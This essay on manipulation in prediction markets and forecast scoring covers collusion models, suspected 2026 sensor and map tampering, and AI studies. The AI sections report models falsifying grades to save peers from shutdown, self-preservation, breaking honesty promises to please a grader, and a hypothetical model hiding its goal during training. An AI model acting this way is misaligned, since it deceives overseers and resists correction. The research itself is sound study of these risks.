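Prediction markets have a good record on elections, sports and software releases. Chakraborty and Das (2014) point out in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* that some traders may be able to influence the result in all three. A congressional staffer may know more than the public about how a vote will go, but may also be able to change it.

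In the model, two traders each receive a private signal of 0 or 1, for instance about the quality of a candidate. The market opens at a price of 0.50. The first trader moves the price, and the second may then move it again or may not take part in the market. Both then vote 0 or 1 simultaneously. A second trader who did not take part in the market votes according to its signal. The contract pays the average of the two votes, which is 0, 0.50 or 1. Each trader earns the score of the price it set minus the score of the price it found, and a market maker covers the cost.

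If the first trader raised the price above 0.50, that trader does best to vote 1 whatever the second trader does. Suppose the first trader set a price of p under the quadratic score. The second trader can move the price to 1 and vote 1, which earns (1 − p)², or move the price back to 0.50 and vote 0, so that the votes average 0.50, which earns (p − 0.50)². These are equal at p = 0.75, so the second trader votes 1 below that price and 0 above it. Chakraborty and Das give the corresponding thresholds as 0.80 for the logarithmic score and about 0.73 for the spherical score.

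The first trader can therefore secure the second trader's vote by leaving it enough profit. If the first trader stops at a price of 0.75 and the second joins in, the first earns 0.50² − 0.25² = 0.1875 and the second earns 0.25² = 0.0625. The market maker pays both amounts. The second trader's vote now depends only on the price the first trader left, not on its own signal.

This arrangement is risky for the first trader, because a second trader who stays away will vote honestly. Chakraborty and Das found that the outcome depends on how likely this is. If the second trader is sufficiently likely to stay away, the first does best to forecast the honest vote. Otherwise, the equilibrium is collusive. An original calculation reproduces one of their examples, in which the first trader thinks there is a 75% chance that the other's signal is 1. Let π be the probability that the second trader stays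 away. Setting the price at 0.75 earns the first trader an average of

0.1875 − 0.0625π,

and setting it at the expected average vote, assuming that a second trader who does turn up will vote 0, earns

(0.375π)².

The two are equal at π ≈ 0.954. A 5% chance that the second trader will take part is therefore enough to make collusion the better choice.

In the collusive equilibrium, the first trader moves the price to 0.75 or 0.25, which reveals only which way they expect the second trader to lean. If the second trader does not appear, that price is the market's final forecast. When the second trader does appear, the final price matches the vote exactly, so someone who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would find nothing wrong. In the other equilibrium, the first trader sets the price to their honest estimate of the average vote, and observers can usually work out the first trader's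 signal from it.

The collusive profit comes out of the market maker's subsidy. If a principal instead paid the two traders the difference between their scores, they would have no joint profit to share, but each would have a reason to secretly break their voting plan. Suppose both planned to vote 1 and one reported 1. The other could secretly report 0.50 and vote 0, which would bring the average vote to 0.50 and earn the defecting trader 0.50² = 0.25.

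Limiting how much each trader can bet may discourage traders from manipulating the event. Wüthrich and colleagues cite a 2017 model by Freeman and others, with more than two participants, that includes a market and a voting stage. If each participant's spending in the market is capped, the voting stage can be designed so that people vote honestly, because the cap keeps the gain from a dishonest vote small. The cap would presumably fail if one person could trade under several names.

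### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Polymarket, a site where people bet money on world events, offers contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris. Until April 2026, it settled them using a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), readings at the station jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and 5°C on the evening of April 15, setting the day's high both times. On April 15, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

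The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, each drawing more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the high on April 15 would not be 18°C. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a bet on the April 6 spike earned $14,000.

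The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering. People on a weather forum suspected that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer. NPR (2026) reported that a trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, and that the authorities were still investigating. The case that a bettor heated the sensor rests on the timing, the unusual trading volume and the winning bets. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't identify anyone.

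If a bettor was responsible, the case closely fits the calculation about Bob. By the evening, other traders had good reason to think that the day's high was settled, and interference is most profitable when everyone else is nearly certain. It would also have been easy, because it only required changing the temperature around one instrument. The possible harm was much larger than the winnings, because pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same readings for takeoffs and landings.

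An earlier case also involved the official record, a map of the front lines in Ukraine published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Polymarket has used the map to settle bets on the war. According to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad in November 2025, just before a bet on the city's capture resolved. The advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft adds that Polymarket had by then paid the winners, and that there was little sign of such an advance.

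ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", and apologized. Its statement didn't mention gambling. According to dev.ua, ISW's website dropped the name of a staff member who had worked on the map the same day, and sources said that ISW had fired this person. ISW would not comment on the dismissal, and it objects to any use of its maps for betting. None of these accounts shows that whoever made the false edit had bet on the result.

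Bettors may also pressure the people who report an event. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

In another case, the bettor's identity is known. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) concerns a US special forces soldier who had bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took part in the raid that captured him. Prosecutors accuse the soldier of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000. In August 2026, the soldier was asking the court to dismiss the indictment, and prosecutors were opposing the request. This looks more like trading on secret information than interference, since one soldier presumably couldn't decide whether the raid took place. But the soldier did bet heavily on an event and help carry it out.

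These cases make it likely that some bettors act on the motive, although no court had yet found that a bettor changed an event or its record. They don't show how often it happens. The Paris spikes stood out because they were large and because a former Météo-France meteorologist, whose company certifies weather insurance at the airport, was watching the station closely. A rise of one degree might have decided a contract without anyone noticing. But reporters write about suspicious contracts and ignore the ones that settle normally, so manipulation could be very rare despite the handful of stories about it.

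Operators have responded in two ways. Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a station at Le Bourget airport on April 19, which protects the old sensor but gives traders a reason to tamper with the new one. It has also referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026). ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes a wider industry effort to curb bets by people with a connection to the event.

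Prosecution changes the calculation by adding a cost that doesn't depend on the forecast. Under zero-sum scoring, getting Bob to withdraw pays only if

0.81k > the cost of doing it + the chance of getting caught × the penalty.

The chance that tampering is caught depends partly on who is looking for it. In Paris, traders were among the first to question the readings. Zero-sum scoring gives the rival a similar reason to look, because the rival loses exactly what the saboteur gains. This helps the principal only if the principal is willing to cancel the scores when the rival proves tampering, and if the rival isn't colluding with the saboteur.

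## What tests of AI models show about their preferences and their concern for other models

An AI model has no shares or savings, so any stake it has in a decision must come from its training or instructions. Hudson's experiments tested zero-sum scoring on neural networks that learned only from their scores. Other researchers have looked for preferences in the language models that people use.

### Zero-sum training in a toy environment

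In each simulated decision, Hudson's network received eight numbers describing the situation and forecast the chances of eight possible outcomes under each of eight actions. A second network with random weights generated the true probabilities. The simulated principal, whose preferences were randomly generated, judged each action by the most favorable forecast for it and chose better-looking actions more often. Training accounted for how each forecast changed the principal's choice, so a network could learn to manipulate the principal.

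With ordinary scoring, the network became very accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility leveled off early. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself because, once the network's forecast for an action is poor, it scores better if the principal avoids that action. Training therefore discourages corrections that would make the action more attractive.

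With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the principal's utility both kept rising. Hudson tried two versions, which performed about equally well. The first scored the network against an exact copy of itself. The second randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts, which gives some evidence about predictors that disagree.

Hudson then tried to remove manipulation from a network that had already learned it. Training against an exact copy worked about as well as training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the decision. Training with two different forecasts worked faster and left the principal better off, perhaps because the principal tried a wider range of actions. The results changed little when Hudson used the mean rule, the quadratic score or more than two predictors.

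A short original calculation shows why the exact copy has this effect. Let π be the principal's chance of taking an action, s the network's expected raw score for that action and c its copy's. The network maximizes the sum of π(s − c) over all actions. A small change in its forecasts changes this total by

Σ (change in π) × (s − c) + Σ π × (change in s).

The copy makes the same forecasts, so s = c and the first sum is zero. Only the reward for accuracy remains.

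Hudson trained these networks on the score alone, so the experiments don't test the effect of outside stakes. If a network also valued an action at v, the total would include an extra term, (change in π) × v, which the copy's score would not cancel.

The principal's randomness would even make small lies worthwhile. In the running example, where A has a 0.60 chance of a good outcome and B has 0.50, suppose the principal takes B with probability

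1/(1 + e^((a − b)/0.1)),

where a and b are the most favorable forecasts for A and B. Honest forecasts give B a 27% chance. Against an honest rival, a predictor with a stake of 0.01 in B does best to overstate B by about 0.03, which raises that chance to 33%. If the principal always took the best-looking action, the same stake would not be enough to make lying pay.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

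In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. One option might offer an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter.

All twelve models were risk-averse, though the degree varied by AI company. They ranked investments consistently and rejected options that were clearly worse. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third, clearly inferior investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts rarely reversed a choice unless the model was nearly indifferent.

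Zero-sum scoring leaves an honest predictor indifferent between the principal's actions, so a preference this sensitive to wording could determine which action a model favors. The penalty for lying would still keep the model honest if the preference were weak.

Risk aversion also matters because a risk-averse forecaster with a stake in an event can use its score as insurance. However, a model that picks cautious investments may simply be giving conventional financial advice. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether models are also cautious about their own scores. They compare the one-letter answers to quick, intuitive human judgments. They also showed that further training could set an open model's risk aversion quite precisely to a chosen level. A principal might use such training to make a predictor indifferent to risk.

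Asking a model about its preferences may not reveal how it will act. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 sets of standard choice questions and then had them play three games. In one game, each token contributed returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. The partner was a simple program whose rule the models knew.

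When answering the questions, all three models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they cared almost entirely about their own. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than their answers suggested. Estimates from one game helped predict behavior in the others, so the models' choices were not arbitrary. A principal that wants to know whether a predictor has a stake would therefore learn more from watching it make similar decisions than from giving it a questionnaire.

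Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value. The models broadly followed these instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.42 in a game about sharing a resource, where 1 meant full compliance. Instructions can therefore give a model a stake in an outcome. For example, a software company could offer a forecasting model with hidden instructions to favor the company's products, and a principal would find it hard to guess how strongly those instructions affected a particular forecast.

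### Do forecasts lean toward welcome outcomes?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether someone would pass an exam. They asked each model separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama measured each model's "skew" as

chance of success − (100 − chance of failure).

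The paper calls a positive skew optimism and a negative one pessimism. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, with skews from about 4 to 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic, at about −5 and −8.

But the formula is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it would give the same result if every success were relabeled a failure. A model that consistently expected good outcomes would have a skew of zero.

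| Forecaster | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical neutral forecaster | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Hypothetical consistent optimist | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average | 57 | 56 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average | 43 | 49 | −8 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave almost the same average probability to good and bad outcomes, and Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that its skew comes from overstating both probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated success as less likely than failure, but the scenarios have no known true probabilities, so that rating could be accurate. The benchmark shows that models' probabilities depend on how the question is worded, but not that 14 of the models lean toward good outcomes.

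The inconsistency still matters to a principal. If a model's two answers add up to 110%, at least one of them is wrong by 5 points or more, and 5 points is half the gap between A and B in the running example. A principal that asks about the success of one action and the failure of another could choose the wrong action even if nobody is trying to mislead it.

The wording effect disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. For instance, if the text gave an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated that figure. Chat training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared, but raised it in all four Llama models.

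### Biased beliefs and chosen reports

A model may overstate how well B will do because it expects B to do well, or because it wants the principal to choose B. In OptimismBench, no decision depended on the answers, so the inconsistencies are not evidence that the models were trying to steer a decision.

Under the optimistic rule, the two motives can lead to the same decision. A sincere forecast of 0.61 for B leads the principal away from A just as a lie would, and the predictor loses the same 0.0121 on average against an honest rival.

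A predictor that lies should respond differently to changes in the incentives than one that sincerely holds a biased belief. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives a predictor with a small stake in the decision a reason to stop lying, but a predictor that sincerely believes the probability is 0.61 will keep reporting it. A predictor that lies to influence the decision should also become honest when it knows that the principal has already decided, while a biased belief should stay the same.

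Whenever the principal takes B, further training on the score penalizes the overstatement, which should gradually correct a biased belief. A predictor with a stake may already know the true probability, so to stop the overstatement, training would have to weaken the stake or make the predictor value its score more.

### Protecting another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models would protect another AI model from being shut down. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), and three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7).

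Some of the tasks resembled a principal's request for an assessment. In one, the model wrote a financial report and had to grade another AI agent from A to C. The figures showed steady losses, so an honest grade was a C, which would lead to the agent's shutdown. In another, the model marked 20 of the agent's answers, which were too poor to pass. The researchers never asked the models to protect the other agent and only told them how well they had worked with it in the past.

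All eight models in the study protected their peers in some way, such as by raising grades or introducing errors. They did so even for uncooperative peers, but more often for cooperative ones. Models also acted more directly against shutdowns, and the often-quoted rate of about 99% refers to that behavior, not to false grading.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, so that the other agent would pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused some tasks and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal harms a principal much less than a false assessment does, because after a refusal the principal can ask someone else.

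An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the scenarios with five of the models, running each condition 50 times. It confirmed that models tilted their evaluations in favor of peers, and mostly confirmed that they did so more for cooperative peers. The size of the effect was less certain. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also failed to reproduce their published results for Gemini 3 Flash when they reran it with their original setup. Its developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

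Both studies measured false grading as a change from a baseline, which helps separate protection from ordinary marking mistakes. But both relied on another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the grades from the transcripts. The replicators checked 50 transcripts by hand. One reader objected that the results were hard to interpret without seeing the transcripts.

The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. This result fits better with a general reluctance to harm others than with loyalty to other AIs in particular. Potter and colleagues proposed such a reluctance as one explanation, according to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026). If that explanation is right, a model could have a stake in any decision that might lead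 to someone losing their job, such as whether to close a factory.

A smaller experiment, in Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, tested whether four models behaved differently when a task mentioned another model. Each model assessed itself, and a poor result could lead to its own shutdown. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of trials when the task mentioned no other model and in 43% when it mentioned one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. Responses in the experiment ranged from overriding the instructions to complying fully, so a principal can't assume that every model has the same stake.

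The scenarios may have encouraged some of this behavior. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. The behavior almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers the objection, but a model may still treat a story about a trusted colleague facing shutdown as a cue to role-play.

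These studies show that models may give false assessments to protect others, but they don't show how much a model would give up to do so. A model lost no accuracy score by raising a grade, so even a very weak preference could have been enough. Under zero-sum scoring against an honest rival, a model would lose score by lying in this way.

The studies also look at concern for the other model's survival, not for its score, and concern for its score does less harm. The two kinds of concern need not occur together, since the models that Abels and colleagues tested cared very little about their partners' payoffs.

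### How training shapes what models value

Song told Kahn that her team did not know why models protect one another. The replication tested three versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, to find the stage of training at which the behavior appeared. The combined rate of the four behaviors it measured was 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1% after successive stages. Later training changed the mix of behaviors more than their combined rate. The researchers could not test the model before its first round of instruction training because it could not yet use the necessary tools.

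Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more common, can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers express concern for other models. These answers earn an average reward of 0.60 because they also happen to be more careful, and the rest earn 0.50. If training made each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share expressing concern would rise to

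0.20 × 0.60/0.52 ≈ 0.23,

even though the concern itself earned nothing. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that played no part in the reward rose when it was correlated with good answers and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread.

The same reasoning can apply to stakes under zero-sum scoring. A predictor that lies against an honest rival lowers its own score, so training should weaken a stake that leads to such lies. Training would not directly weaken a stake that two predictors served by understating A together, or one that never affected their forecasts during training.

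In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could eventually show whether a particular training program makes a predictor care more or less about things other than its own score.

Training may strengthen a model's interest in the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, one on documents stating that the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. If a model's behavior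 follows what the grader supposedly rewards, the two copies should act differently.

In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

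The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues also found the effect beyond o3, in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

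Other training runs may not have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL*, an online post, offers a hypothesis that could explain such differences. In its toy model, thinking about the reward is more likely to prevail as training covers more varied tasks, because that strategy works in all of them. If the hypothesis is correct, models with broader training should be more interested in their scores.

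### If a model cares mainly about its score

Hudson's proof requires predictors that try only to maximize their zero-sum scores. Such a predictor would expose a rival's error even if the principal then shut the rival down. If training makes models give more weight to their scores, future predictors could fit the proof's assumptions better than current ones do.

Zero-sum scoring could also remove such a model's incentive to get the principal to ask more questions. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast for a yes-or-no event earns at least 0.75 on average, so each extra question would raise the model's expected total. With zero-sum scoring, two honest predictors with the same beliefs each have an expected score of zero, however many questions they answer. A predictor that was better informed than its rival would still benefit from more questions, because it could expect to win.

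However, the model has to aim for the zero-sum score. The late version of o3 acted on what it believed the grader rewarded, and the researchers could change that belief with false documents. A forecasting model that believed its graders liked reassuring answers might give them, regardless of what the principal's formula rewarded. A model that had learned to seek high scores in general might aim for a high raw score, and would again have a reason to favor predictable actions.

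The model might also stop being honest when nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking a grader's approval has nothing to guide it toward its developers' intentions when there is no grader. A principal often can't score a forecast for years, for instance a forecast of a policy's long-term effects. If the model could tell that a forecast would never be scored, even a tiny stake in the decision would make it lie.

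Some models could seek high scores only to serve another goal, for example by keeping their developers from changing that goal. During training, such a model would give the same honest forecasts as one that cared about its score for its own sake, so good performance in training cannot show which motive a predictor has. The model with another goal would have a reason to stop forecasting honestly once its developers could no longer change it, or once a single decision mattered more to it than all its future scores.

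A predictor that cares strongly about its score also has a reason to influence how that score is recorded. The suspected tampering with a Paris thermometer shows how a forecaster might profit by changing a measurement instead of improving a forecast. A model with access to the principal's computers could have a similar opportunity.

### Measuring a model's stake

None of these studies combined a scored forecast, a principal that acts on it and a model with a stake in the action. Hudson's networks had no stake beyond their own score, and the models in the peer-preservation study were not scored for accuracy.

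An experiment could combine all three. Two language models would read that action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 50%. One would also read that the principal would shut down a trusted peer if the principal took A. Both models would forecast each action's chance of success, and the principal would take the action with the most favorable forecast. Each model would receive k times the difference between its own quadratic score and the other's.

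Stating the probabilities would help rule out biased beliefs, because every model in OptimismBench could repeat a stated figure. The researchers would also need a version of the test in which the shutdown did not depend on the choice, and another in which the principal had already decided. They would have to vary the order of the actions too, since Buchanan and Foster found that order can affect a model's preferences.

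An experimenter could then measure the size of the stake by changing k. Steering the principal to B lowers the model's score by about 0.01k, so a model that lied at k = 10 but not at k = 100 would value its peer's survival at between 0.1 and 1 units of score. If changing k made no difference, the model might have a very large stake or might not care about the score.

A number in a prompt may mean little to a model, so the researchers could first train both models on zero-sum scores. They could also teach the model about its peer through documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader's preferences. This might make the test harder for the model to recognize.

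Giving both models the same stake would test whether they understate A's probability together. A real principal could not detect this from the scores, but the researchers could, because they would know the true probability was 0.60.
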